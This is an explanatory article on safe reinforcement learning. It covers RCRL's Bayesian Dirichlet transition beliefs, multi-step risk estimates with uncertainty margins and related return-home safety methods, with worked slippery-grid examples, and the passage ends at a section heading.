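# Safe reinforcement learning with Bayesian transition beliefs and a maximum acceptable risk

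## The problem and the agent's beliefs about transitions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it according to what happens. Over many trials, the agent learns to favour actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds the constraint that the agent must avoid certain situations, such as those in which a robot would break or a person would get hurt. This is hardest during training, when the agent does not yet know how its environment responds to its actions. One approach is for the agent to keep a probability distribution over the possible responses. It can then estimate how likely each available action is to lead to one of these situations, and reject any action whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit.

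*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) turned this approach into an algorithm, Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL), for environments whose states are few enough to list. Everything else in the algorithm depends on the agent's belief about its environment.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The standard model of an environment in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$. Each action also yields a reward $R(s,a)$, which may be random. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

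The main test of RCRL uses a 20-by-20 grid, which gives 400 states. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and can move right, up, left or down, or stay put. The floor is slippery, so each action has its intended outcome with probability 96% and each of the other four outcomes with probability 1%. To reach the goal, the agent has to cross a narrow bridge with unsafe cells on either side. An episode, which is one run from the start, ends when the agent reaches the goal, for a reward of 1, or enters an unsafe cell, for a reward of 0.

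A policy is a rule for choosing actions: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each brings in, shrinking the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the average total for a run that starts in state $s$ is

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\big]$$

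On the grid, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the shortest possible crossing takes 22 steps, so the reward at the end of a perfect run counts for about 0.11 at the start. The Q-value of a state-action pair is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could earn the most reward just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

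Q-learning estimates those values by trial. The agent keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ per pair. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, it replaces the old entry with a blend:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,Q(s,a) + \mu\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The large bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that looks best in the new state. The learning rate $\mu$ sets how far the entry moves towards this total. Q-learning is appealing partly because the agent never writes down a transition probability, so the method works even when the agent knows nothing about its environment.

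### Why ordinary exploration runs into unsafe states

It also means that the agent learns which actions are dangerous by taking them. Suppose the designer attaches a penalty of −1 to unsafe cells and the table starts at zero. The entry for stepping right, off the bridge, stays at zero, the same as the entry for any untried harmless action, until the agent steps right and falls. With the learning rate of 0.85 that Mitta and colleagues use, the entry then drops to −0.85. This changes the entry for only one action in one cell. The next cell along the bridge has its own entry for stepping right, which stays at zero until the agent falls from there too.

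In theory, Q-learning converges to the right values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. A related assumption, ergodicity, is that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy, so the agent can recover from any mistake. Both assumptions are reasonable for a video game that can be restarted, but *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) points out that many physical systems may break before exploration is complete. On the slippery grid, agents running Q-learning with a penalty entered an unsafe cell in 990.5 of 1,500 episodes, averaged over ten agents, and made almost no successful crossings in the first 500.

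Hasanbeig and colleagues base their approach on how people usually learn to control a machine. A novice helicopter pilot lifts slightly off the ground, lands at once, and does it again, hovering a little longer each time. The pilot starts with some expectation of how the helicopter will respond, corrects it after every attempt, and tries only manoeuvres that still leave a safe landing within reach. At first this excludes the manoeuvres of a fully trained pilot, but they become safe to try as the novice learns.

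### What the agent can see and what it has to infer

RCRL assumes that the agent can tell safe states from unsafe ones within an observation boundary of $O$ steps. The boundary is two steps on the grid and three in a Pacman maze that serves as a second test. A robot with short-range sensors is in roughly this position, since it can detect nearby hazards but may know nothing of distant ones. Mitta and colleagues treat this perception as error-free, though they remark that a probability could replace the yes-or-no label when sensor readings are uncertain. They assume less than earlier work on shields, which are components that restrict a learning agent to actions judged safe enough. By their account, those shields need a view of the entire MDP to build a model of what is dangerous.

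The agent does not know $P$. It can see that the cell to its left is unsafe, but it does not know how often an attempt to go right moves it left instead.

At each step of RCRL, the agent uses its transition belief to estimate, for every action available in the current state, the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next $m$ steps. It computes this with a short recursion over the states within reach, with $m$ no larger than $O$. It then adds a margin for its uncertainty and rules out every action whose total exceeds the risk threshold $\Phi_{max}$. It picks one of the remaining actions, favouring high Q-values, or takes the action with the lowest expected risk if none remain. After observing the next state and the reward, it updates the transition belief and the Q-value for the state-action pair it just tried. Mitta and colleagues describe this as a double learner, with an optimistic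 half that runs Q-learning to pursue reward and a pessimistic half that maintains the belief and rules out actions. Since the pessimistic half only narrows the choice of actions, they argue that another reward learner could replace Q-learning.

### One Dirichlet distribution per state-action pair

Take a single pair, say "move right" in one particular cell. The environment's response is a draw from a categorical distribution, the formal name for a loaded die: outcome $j$ comes up with probability $p_j$, and the $p_j$ add up to 1. The agent does not know the loading. Its belief is therefore a distribution over possible loadings, and the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_j$ per outcome and the density

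$$f(q_1,\dots,q_K) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{K} q_j^{\alpha_j - 1}$$

for every list of non-negative numbers $q_j$ that adds up to 1. A parameter that is large relative to the others puts the weight on loadings in which its outcome is common. Large parameters all round concentrate the belief tightly.

The attraction of this choice lies in what happens when an observation arrives. Say the agent moves right and gets outcome $k$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each loading by the probability of the observation under that loading, and this probability is simply $q_k$. Hence

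$$f(q \mid \text{outcome } k) \;\propto\; q_k \prod_{j} q_j^{\alpha_j-1} \;=\; q_k^{(\alpha_k+1)-1}\prod_{j\neq k} q_j^{\alpha_j-1}$$

which is another Dirichlet density, with $\alpha_k$ raised by 1 and every other parameter as it was. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. The practical benefit is that the agent has no integral to compute and no history to store. Learning consists of adding 1 to one number, and after any amount of training the posterior parameters are the prior parameters plus the transition counts.

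RCRL needs the mean of this belief and its covariances. With $\alpha_0$ for the sum of the parameters, they are

$$\bar p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}[p_j,p_k] = \frac{\alpha_j(\delta_{jk}\,\alpha_0 - \alpha_k)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $j=k$ gives the variance of a single probability, $\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)/(\alpha_0+1)$, which shrinks as observations pile up in $\alpha_0$. Between two different outcomes the covariance is negative, because probability that goes to one has to come from the others.

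The mean alone is a usable estimate of $P$, but it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. With five outcomes, parameters of 1 each and parameters of 100 each both give every outcome a mean probability of 20%, but the standard deviation is 16.3 percentage points in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The variance of the belief measures only the agent's uncertainty about how slippery the floor is. More data reduces that uncertainty but doesn't make the floor less slippery.

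RCRL shares this model with earlier work. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) traces holding a distribution over unknown transition parameters back to Dearden and co-authors in 1999, and interprets the Dirichlet parameters as counts. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), the survey that RCRL cites for its model, gives two reasons for using the Bayesian approach in general. It lets the choice between exploring and exploiting depend on the agent's uncertainty, and it can incorporate prior knowledge.

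A Bayes-adaptive MDP uses the same counts more thoroughly by making them part of the state, so that the agent can take into account what it will learn when it plans. However, this MDP has infinitely many states and can be solved exactly only over a finite horizon from a given starting point. RCRL needs less computation because it calculates with the current belief, takes one action, updates the belief, and then recalculates.

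*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still use a Dirichlet belief for each state-action pair, with the same count update. The second paper also assumes that training visits every state-action pair with at least some minimum probability. This assumption does not transfer well to safe exploration, because an agent that refuses dangerous actions will not generally satisfy it.

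### Three priors on the slippery grid

Before the first observation, the accuracy of the agent's beliefs depends entirely on the prior. Mitta and colleagues try three priors. Prior 1, which they call completely uninformative, sets every parameter to 1, so all possible sets of outcome probabilities are equally likely. Priors 2 and 3 set the parameter for the intended move to 12 and 96 respectively, and the parameter for each other outcome to 1.

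With five possible outcomes, the parameters add up to 5 for Prior 1, 16 for Prior 2 and 100 for Prior 3. The mean probability of a particular slip, such as moving left when the agent meant to go right, is therefore 1/5 (20%), 1/16 (6.25%) or 1/100 (1%). The true probability is 1%, so Prior 3 is right on average from the start, while Prior 2 overstates the probability of each slip about sixfold and Prior 1 twentyfold.

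The sum of the parameters, $\alpha_0$, also determines how much data it takes to change the agent's beliefs. If the agent has tried a state-action pair $n$ times and seen outcome $j$ in $n_j$ of them, the new mean probability of $j$ is $(\alpha_j+n_j)/(\alpha_0+n)$, so the prior has the same weight as $\alpha_0$ observations. The table uses this formula to compute the mean probability of one particular slip.

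| Observations for this pair | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Prior 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.25% | 1% |
| 1 intended move | 16.7% | 5.9% | 0.99% |
| 5 intended moves | 10% | 4.8% | 0.95% |
| 20 intended moves | 4% | 2.8% | 0.83% |
| This slip, on the first try | 33.3% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 intended moves, then this slip | 18.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% |

Under Prior 1, five uneventful moves halve the estimate, and a single slip then raises it almost back to its original value. Under Prior 3, the same five moves barely change the estimate. A slip still doubles it, because the parameter for that slip goes from 1 to 2, but the estimate was small to begin with. This stability helps when the prior is accurate, but an agent with a confident prior that understates the danger will accept actions it should refuse until enough slips have corrected its beliefs.

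Even under Prior 1, the "completely uninformative" one, the agent seems to know from the start that an action takes it to an adjacent cell or leaves it where it is. It does not know which of these five outcomes its action favours. A mean of 20% follows only if the Dirichlet distribution covers five outcomes. If it covered all 400 cells with a parameter of 1 each, every cell would start at 0.25% and count as one step away, and an observation boundary of two steps would make no sense. The 6.25% and 1% that Mitta and colleagues report for Priors 2 and 3 also fit five outcomes.

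### What the belief takes for granted

The agent's belief is a finite table with five parameters for each of 2,000 state-action pairs, since the grid has 400 cells and five actions. An environment whose states are camera images or joint angles has no such list of pairs to count over.

The agent also learns nothing about one state-action pair from observing another. When it slips in one cell, its belief about the adjacent cell does not change, even if the floor is the same throughout. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) states this assumption formally by writing the joint prior over all transition probabilities as the product of the priors for the separate pairs. The covariance between beliefs about different pairs is therefore zero, which simplifies later calculations.

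Learning about each state-action pair separately takes a lot of data. Under Prior 1, the agent must take one action in one cell 95 times without slipping before its mean probability for a given slip falls to the true 1%. Doing that for all 2,000 pairs would take 190,000 moves, and a run of 500 episodes with at most 400 steps each allows no more than 200,000. The agent does not need to know every pair that well, since much of the grid is far from any danger. Even so, it could learn much faster with a model that shares evidence between similar states. Such models exist, but they require assumptions about which states are alike.

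The transition probabilities also have to stay constant. The agent never discards old counts, so a transition from the first episode weighs as much as one from the last. Suppose the agent starts from Prior 1 and takes one action in one cell 1,000 times without slipping, and then the floor ices over. After ten slips in a row to the same side, its mean estimate of that slip's probability is still only 11/1,015, or about 1.1%. The counts can model random behavior if its probabilities are fixed. In the Pacman test, for example, the ghost moves toward the agent's next location with probability 90% and otherwise moves at random. If the ghost learned from earlier chases, its behavior would change over time and the model would no longer be valid.

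### From Cautious RL to RCRL

RCRL grew out of Cautious RL, which Hasanbeig and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in 2020. Cautious RL already had much of the same architecture, including the optimistic and pessimistic learners, the limited field of view, a risk estimate covering the next few steps, and a critical probability at which the agent has to avoid an action. Unlike in RCRL, the designer wrote the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach the target and never enter an unsafe state", and the algorithm translated the formula into rewards.

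The 2020 paper describes the agent's starting belief as a set of Dirichlet distributions, but to estimate a transition's probability, the algorithm only divides the number of times an action led to a given state by the number of times the agent took that action. The counters start so that the first observed transition gets probability 1. After one successful move right, the agent therefore concludes that moving right always succeeds. With a Dirichlet belief whose parameters all started at 1, the estimated probability of success would have risen from 20% to 33%.

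Hasanbeig and colleagues had no variance to use, so they made the agent cautious through two schedules. The agent looks ahead as far as it can see on its first visit to a state and only one step ahead after many visits. At first it may choose only the least risky action, and it is allowed more actions as the visits accumulate. Both schedules depend on how often the agent has been in a state and not on what it observed there, so its caution decreases as quickly in a state with erratic transitions as in one with regular transitions.

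*Risk-Aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2022), a NeurIPS workshop paper, introduced the variance. Its agent updates Dirichlet-categorical models by Bayesian inference and approximates moments of its belief about the risk, which in RCRL are the mean and the variance. The 2023 paper extends this work, replaces the logical formula with an ordinary discounted reward, and contains the proofs and pseudo-code. A shorter version under the same title (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2024. It keeps the definitions, the belief update and the three priors, and refers readers to the longer text for the proofs. The phrase "rigorous theoretical guarantees" appears in the workshop abstract but not in the AAAI abstract, which still mentions keeping safety violations bounded at any point during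 learning.

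## Estimating the probability of entering an unsafe state

The agent has beliefs about single transitions, but an accident may take several. Suppose that on the slippery grid the agent stands in cell A, with cell B to its right and an unsafe cell to the right of B. Moving right from A does no harm by itself. If the agent then turns back, only a slip can take it into the unsafe cell, but if it moves right again, it will almost certainly end up there. The risk of moving right from A is therefore undefined until we specify what the agent will do afterwards.

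Predicting the agent's real choices would require looking further and further ahead. In B, the agent will again look $m$ steps ahead, one step further than it could look from A, and its choice will depend partly on what it finds there. The choice after that will depend on states still further away. Mitta and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that, after the first action, the agent always takes the action with the lowest expected risk according to its current belief. The $m$-step risk of an action is then the probability of entering an unsafe state within $m$ steps if the agent takes that action now and follows this "expected safest policy" afterwards.

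### The backward recursion

The calculation starts at the end of the horizon and works back to the present. When no steps remain, the risk of a state depends only on the state itself:

$$\bar\varrho^{\,0}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent can see that } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a safe state with $n+1$ steps remaining, the risk of an action is the average risk of the possible next states, weighted by the mean transition probabilities $\bar p$ from the agent's belief. The risk of the state is that of its safest action:

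$$\bar\varrho^{\,n+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\; \bar\varrho^{\,n}(s'), \qquad \bar\varrho^{\,n+1}(s) = \min_{a}\, \bar\varrho^{\,n+1}(s,a)$$

An unsafe state keeps a risk of 1 in every round, because an agent that reaches it has already failed to stay safe. After $m$ rounds, the agent has one risk estimate, $\bar\varrho^{\,m}(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in its current state $s$.

This calculation is small enough for the agent to repeat before every move. With $m=2$ on the grid, the agent can be in any of five cells after one step, and each cell has five actions, so it computes 25 one-step averages. It then computes five more averages to get the two-step risks of the actions available now.

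### Two steps from an unsafe cell

In the example, the agent can enter the unsafe cell within two steps only by passing through B. The two-step risk of an action in A is therefore the probability that it leads to B, multiplied by the risk of the safest action in B. Turning back is one of the safest actions in B, and its risk is the probability of one slip to the right. The table gives the results for the three priors before the agent has observed anything.

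| | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Prior 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right from A leads to B | 20% | 75% | 96% |
| Safest action in B slips into the unsafe cell | 20% | 6.25% | 1% |
| Two-step risk of moving right from A | 4% | 4.7% | 0.96% |
| Two-step risk of any other action in A | 4% | 0.39% | 0.01% |

Prior 3 matches the real floor, so 0.96% is the correct two-step risk for an agent that behaves as the definition assumes. This risk, before the agent adds its margin for uncertainty, is just under the 1% threshold that Mitta and colleagues use in several runs.

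The estimated risk of moving right is slightly lower under Prior 1 than under Prior 2, even though Prior 1 overstates the probability of every slip much more. This is because an agent with Prior 1 expects only a 20% chance of reaching B, which outweighs its higher estimate of the risk there. Prior 1 also gives every other action in A a risk of 4%, including moving away from the danger. This estimate is too high for an agent that acts safely, and it doesn't help the agent choose a direction.

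Under Prior 1, all five actions in B have an estimated risk of 20%, including moving right into the unsafe cell. The recursion uses only the lowest risk in B, so the agent's two-step estimate for moving right from A is 4% however it breaks the tie. The true risk does depend on how the tie is broken, because Mitta and colleagues define it as the probability under the real transitions when the agent follows the actions it believes to be safest. It is 0.96% if the agent turns back in B, and 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, if it moves right. The tie disappears after a few observations, but the agent can still mistake a dangerous action for the safest one, so the true risk it is trying to estimate changes as it learns.

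### When the agent goes on exploring

Mitta and colleagues justify assuming safe behaviour with the example of a novice pilot, who tries something slightly new and then lands. They reason that learning under risk means taking small risks, each followed by a "safety mode" that lasts until the learner is back in a state it is confident about. On this view, the relevant risk of an action is the chance of an accident if the agent retreats immediately afterwards.

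However, RCRL makes the agent retreat only when no action passes the threshold. When at least one action passes, the agent's next action may be riskier than the one used in the recursion, in which case the estimate understates the risk.

The size of the error depends on what the agent does in B. Even if its belief about the floor is correct, an agent that chose among the five actions in B at random would have a 20% chance of entering the unsafe cell on its next step. The two-step risk of moving right from A would then be 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2%, which is twenty times the estimate. RCRL's filter blocks moving right in B once the agent has learned that it is dangerous. But if B also offered an action with a 30% chance of an accident, that action could pass the filter under the loosest threshold in the experiments, 33%, if the margin for uncertainty were small. If the agent took that action, the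 two-step risk of moving right from A would be 28.8%, thirty times the estimate.

After every move, the agent recalculates the risk of its next action before taking it. This limits the risk of each step separately, but it doesn't make the number calculated in A a forecast of what an exploring agent will experience.

### The worst-case estimate in Cautious RL

Cautious RL, the 2020 predecessor, made the opposite assumption. Hasanbeig and colleagues calculate the probability of remaining safe if the agent takes the *most* dangerous action at every later step. Their recursion starts with $u_H(x)=1$ for each visible safe state and 0 for every other state, and then works backwards for $H$ steps:

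$$u_k(x) = \min_a \sum_{x'} \hat P(x' \mid x,a)\,u_{k+1}(x'), \qquad U_H(s,a) = 1-\sum_{x'} \hat P(x' \mid s,a)\,u_0(x')$$

Here $\hat P$ is the point estimate from transition counts, and $U_H$ is the estimated risk of taking action $a$ now. The minimum has a different effect than in RCRL because it applies to the probability of staying safe rather than the probability of an accident.

In the example, the most dangerous action in B is to move right. With $H=1$, which covers the move from A and one step after it, the risk of moving right from A under the true transition probabilities is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92%, compared with 0.96% in RCRL. These figures are the upper and lower bounds on the two-step risk for an agent with accurate transition estimates. An exploring agent's actual risk lies between them.

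The agent's later choices can't make a worst-case estimate too low, but such an estimate assigns a very high risk to almost any step towards a hazard. This helps explain why Hasanbeig and colleagues could set their critical probability as high as 0.82 on a grid where the intended move succeeds 85% of the time. The same limit on a best-case estimate would exclude very few actions. They recommend that in practice, when the environment is unknown, the designer choose the limit conservatively.

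Shortening the horizon as the agent revisits a state can only lower these estimates and allow more actions, because the worst-case policy has fewer chances to cause an accident. RCRL instead keeps the horizon $m$ constant and lowers the confidence it requires.

The two methods also treat unseen states differently. In the 2020 formulas, a state outside the visible area starts with a zero probability of being safe. Taken literally, the formulas can therefore assign a high risk to moves across open floor. For example, suppose an agent can see two steps, uses $H=2$ and believes that its moves always succeed. Its estimated risk of moving one cell is 100%, because the worst-case policy can then take it two cells further, out of the visible area. Its estimated risk of staying put is zero, because two later steps can't take it out of view. The problem disappears when $H$ falls to 1. In RCRL, a state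 the agent can't see counts as safe, which would be dangerous without a limit on the horizon.

### The observation boundary and the horizon

The observation boundary $O$ limits the number of steps $m$ over which risk can be estimated. As long as $m$ is no larger than $O$, the agent can see every state that can affect the $m$-step risk, so any of these states not seen to be unsafe is safe. If $m$ were larger, the recursion would assign zero risk to unseen hazards.

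An agent with Prior 1 that stands one cell to the left of A is three steps from the unsafe cell. Its belief implies a three-step risk of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, for every action. If it could see only two steps but used $m=3$, it would calculate a risk of zero. This estimate would be no lower than with $m=2$, but it would no longer equal the $m$-step risk implied by the agent's belief.

Within the boundary, the designer can choose any horizon. A longer horizon lets the agent detect hazards earlier but requires more computation. It also raises risk estimates generally, since a run that enters an unsafe state within two steps has also done so within three. Lowering the risk threshold could therefore produce some of the same extra caution. Mitta and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss why their Pacman agent did slightly better with $m=3$ than with $m=2$.

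A short horizon cannot detect every trap. For example, a conveyor belt might carry the agent along three cells and then drop it into an unsafe one, whatever the agent does. Even if the agent knows exactly how the belt works, stepping onto it has a two-step risk of zero, because the accident comes on the fourth step. The estimate first rises on the belt's second cell, where it is 100% for every action, so refusing actions no longer helps. To refuse the first move, the agent would have needed a four-step horizon and sensors that reach that far. A dead-end corridor in Pacman can trap the agent in the same way if the ghost follows it in.

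Some traps contain no unsafe state. A rover that drives into a crater it can't climb out of may be undamaged, but it can't explore any further. If the designer has labelled only collisions and falls as unsafe, the $m$-step risk of entering the crater is zero for every $m$.

### Requiring that the agent can return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a definition of safety that covers both kinds of trap. They ask whether the agent could still get home. Suppose an operator recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is δ-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that takes the agent back to its home state $s_0$ with probability at least $\delta$:

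$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{\pi_o}\big[\Pr\nolimits^{P}_{\pi_r}(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T)\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \delta$$

The outer average is over the transition probabilities $P$ that the agent considers possible under its belief $\beta$. The agent has no deadline for returning, so a trap counts against the policy however long the trap takes to close. The agent may take actions it can't undo immediately, provided that some longer route leads back.

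The same return policy has to work across the whole belief. Suppose the agent can enter a room with two exits, knows that exactly one leads home, and has no idea which. If the wrong exit is a dead end, a successful return policy exists in each of the two possible worlds, but the agent doesn't know which one to follow. Its probability of getting home is therefore 50% under this definition.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety depends on the whole policy, not only on which actions the agent is allowed to take. An action with a 10% chance of stranding the agent may be acceptable once, but an agent that repeats it indefinitely will eventually get stranded. This is a problem for any method that approves actions one at a time, as RCRL does.

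Planning with the mean transition probabilities can also overestimate the probability of returning. Suppose the only way home is through a door that either always opens or never does, and the agent considers both equally likely. The mean probability that an attempt succeeds is 50%. If the agent treats attempts as independent, it concludes that it will get through eventually with probability 100%. The correct probability is 50%, because if one attempt fails, all the others will too. RCRL's recursion also multiplies mean probabilities, but over two or three steps it can count the same unknown transition only a few times, whereas the calculation for a plan to return at any time in the future can count it without limit.

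### Why the exact problem is hard, and how the relaxation works

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by reducing 3SAT, a standard hard problem, to a question about getting home. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. In the reduction, the route home runs through each clause in turn, and each condition is a passage that is open only if its variable has the right value. The agent considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies the formula.

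This proof needs a belief in which one unknown fact controls several transitions, because a variable may appear in many clauses. RCRL's separate Dirichlet distributions exclude such connections, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. Moldovan and Abbeel's method does need these connections, because an agent that has to judge a place before visiting it must learn about it from somewhere else. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) likewise lists their method among several that rely on similarity between state-action pairs. RCRL relies instead on the agent's ability to see nearby unsafe states.

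The relaxation replaces the belief with a single MDP that uses the mean transition probabilities, and charges a penalty wherever those probabilities are uncertain. For any quantity that lies between 0 and 1 under every possible $P$, such as the probability of getting home, subtracting the following penalty at each step gives a lower bound on its true average:

$$-\sigma_{s,a} = -\sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar p(s' \mid s,a))\big]$$

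The penalty is the average probability that the mean assigns to the wrong next states. It is zero if the agent knows the transition exactly. For the door it is 0.5, since the mean assigns half of the probability to the wrong next state whichever way the door turns out. An attempt then contributes a 50% chance of getting home minus the penalty of 0.5, so the lower bound on the probability of return is zero. The true probability is 50%, and the mean alone gave 100%. The relaxation errs on the safe side, in this case underestimating the true probability by 50 percentage points.

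With this bound, the agent can plan in two stages. It first finds the best policy for returning home. This is an ordinary MDP problem, and its solution gives a lower bound on the chance of return from every state. The agent then finds the exploration policy from which it expects to learn the most while keeping the bound on its overall chance of return at $\delta$ or above. Linear programming solves both problems efficiently. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and plans again. The pseudo-code also resets the home state to the agent's current position each time, so the return requirement starts afresh at every step, much as RCRL's risk estimate does.

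Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using real elevation data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter places it couldn't leave. They measured how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps by the reduction in entropy. Without a safety constraint, the reduction was 3,214 before the rover got stuck in a crater. With $\delta=0.98$ it was 7,680, and with $\delta=0.70$ it was 35,975. A constraint of 0.98 that used only the mean transition probabilities did as badly as no constraint, which supports the argument about the door. The results come from one simulated area, but they show that a safety constraint can increase what an agent learns if the run would otherwise end early.

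This approach requires much more computation than RCRL's local calculation. Planning covered all 5,000 cells of the map and took about 5.9 seconds per step at $\delta=0.98$, compared with 1.6 seconds without the safety constraint. The agent also needs a prior for terrain it hasn't seen, whereas RCRL's calculation doesn't extend beyond its horizon.

Later work reduced these demands by assuming that actions have predictable outcomes. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees that the agent can return, with less computation, but only for deterministic MDPs. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, allow the transitions to be unknown as long as similar actions in similar states have similar results. Their agent starts with a set of states it knows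 to be safe and takes a new action only if every outcome consistent with its observations leaves a way back to that set. This makes a safe return certain, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's method gives only a probability of it. On the slippery grid, however, the rule would keep the agent off the bridge entirely, because any action taken beside an unsafe cell can make the agent slip into it.

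## Allowing for uncertainty in the risk estimate

Suppose an agent with Prior 2 stands beside an unsafe cell and compares two actions. It has never tried the first. It has taken the second 144 times and slipped into the unsafe cell nine times. The mean probability of that slip is 1/16 for the untried action and 10/160 for the familiar one, so both have an expected one-step risk of 6.25%. However, the standard deviation is 5.9 percentage points for the untried action and 1.9 for the familiar one. Under the agent's belief, the probability that the true risk exceeds 15% is 8.7% for the untried action and about 0.02% for the familiar one.

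The mean hides this difference because it mixes the randomness of the floor with the agent's ignorance. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) points out that if an agent is certain every action has a fixed outcome but doesn't know which outcome, the mean transition probabilities still look random.

The case for more caution with the untried action is that the designer's limit applies to the true risk, and the estimate for that action comes entirely from the prior. Mitta and colleagues also warn that an agent guided only by expected risk may choose an action whose estimate is slightly lower but much less certain. However, the extra uncertainty does not make an accident more likely in this example. If the agent moves only once, its chance of an accident is 6.25% with either action. If it repeats one of the actions ten times, the chance of at least one accident is 40% with the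 untried action and 47% with the other, because an action that turns out to be safe stays safe on every attempt.

### The risk as a polynomial

To find out how uncertain a multi-step risk is, Mitta and colleagues keep the recursion's choice of safest action in every state and replace each mean transition probability with a variable. The result, $g^m(s,a)[\mathbf{x}]$, is a polynomial with one term for each path into an unsafe state, and each term is the product of the transition variables along its path.

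In the example of cells A and B, only one path leads to an accident, so the polynomial for moving right from A is $g = xy$. Here $x$ is the probability that moving right from A leads to B, and $y$ is the probability that the agent slips into the unsafe cell when it turns back in B.

The function $g$ gives the true $m$-step risk when evaluated at the true probabilities, and the estimate $\bar\varrho^{\,m}(s,a)$ when evaluated at the means. Evaluating it at the uncertain probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ from the agent's belief gives a random variable $\varrho^m(s,a)$, the believed risk, whose variance measures the agent's uncertainty.

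Mitta and colleagues approximate this variance with the delta method, a standard statistical technique that replaces a curved function with its tangent at the mean. The first-order Taylor expansion is

$$g[\mathbf{p}] \approx g[\bar{\mathbf{p}}] + \sum_{s',b,j} \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_b^{s'j}}\left(p_b^{s'j} - \bar p_b^{s'j}\right)$$

where $p_b^{s'j}$ is the probability that action $b$ in state $s'$ leads to state $j$, and the derivatives are taken at the mean. Each bracket averages to zero, so the expected value of the right-hand side is $g[\bar{\mathbf{p}}]$, the estimate that the agent already has. Squaring the sum and averaging gives one covariance for every pair of transition probabilities. Because the agent holds independent beliefs about different state-action pairs, only covariances within a single pair remain:

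$$\bar V^m(s,a) = \sum_{s',b}\;\sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_b^{s'j}}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_b^{s'k}}\;\mathrm{Cov}\!\left[p_b^{s'j},\,p_b^{s'k}\right]$$

Each derivative measures how much the total risk rises when one transition becomes more likely. A poorly known transition therefore adds to the variance only if it affects the chance of an accident.

For $g=xy$, the derivatives are $\bar y$ and $\bar x$. Prior 3 has means of 0.96 and 0.01, and variances of 0.00038 for $x$ and 0.000098 for $y$. Hence

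$$\bar V = \bar y^2\,\mathrm{Var}[x] + \bar x^2\,\mathrm{Var}[y] = 0.01^2 \times 0.00038 + 0.96^2 \times 0.000098 \approx 0.00009$$

The standard deviation is 0.0095, almost as large as the mean risk of 0.0096. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about the slip in B.

The covariances matter when one action can fail in several ways. Suppose the agent has unsafe cells on both sides. Under Prior 2, its one-step risk of walking straight ahead is 12.5%, the sum of two slip probabilities. Adding only their variances would give a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, but the correct value is 8.0 because the two probabilities have a negative covariance.

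### When the mean is exact

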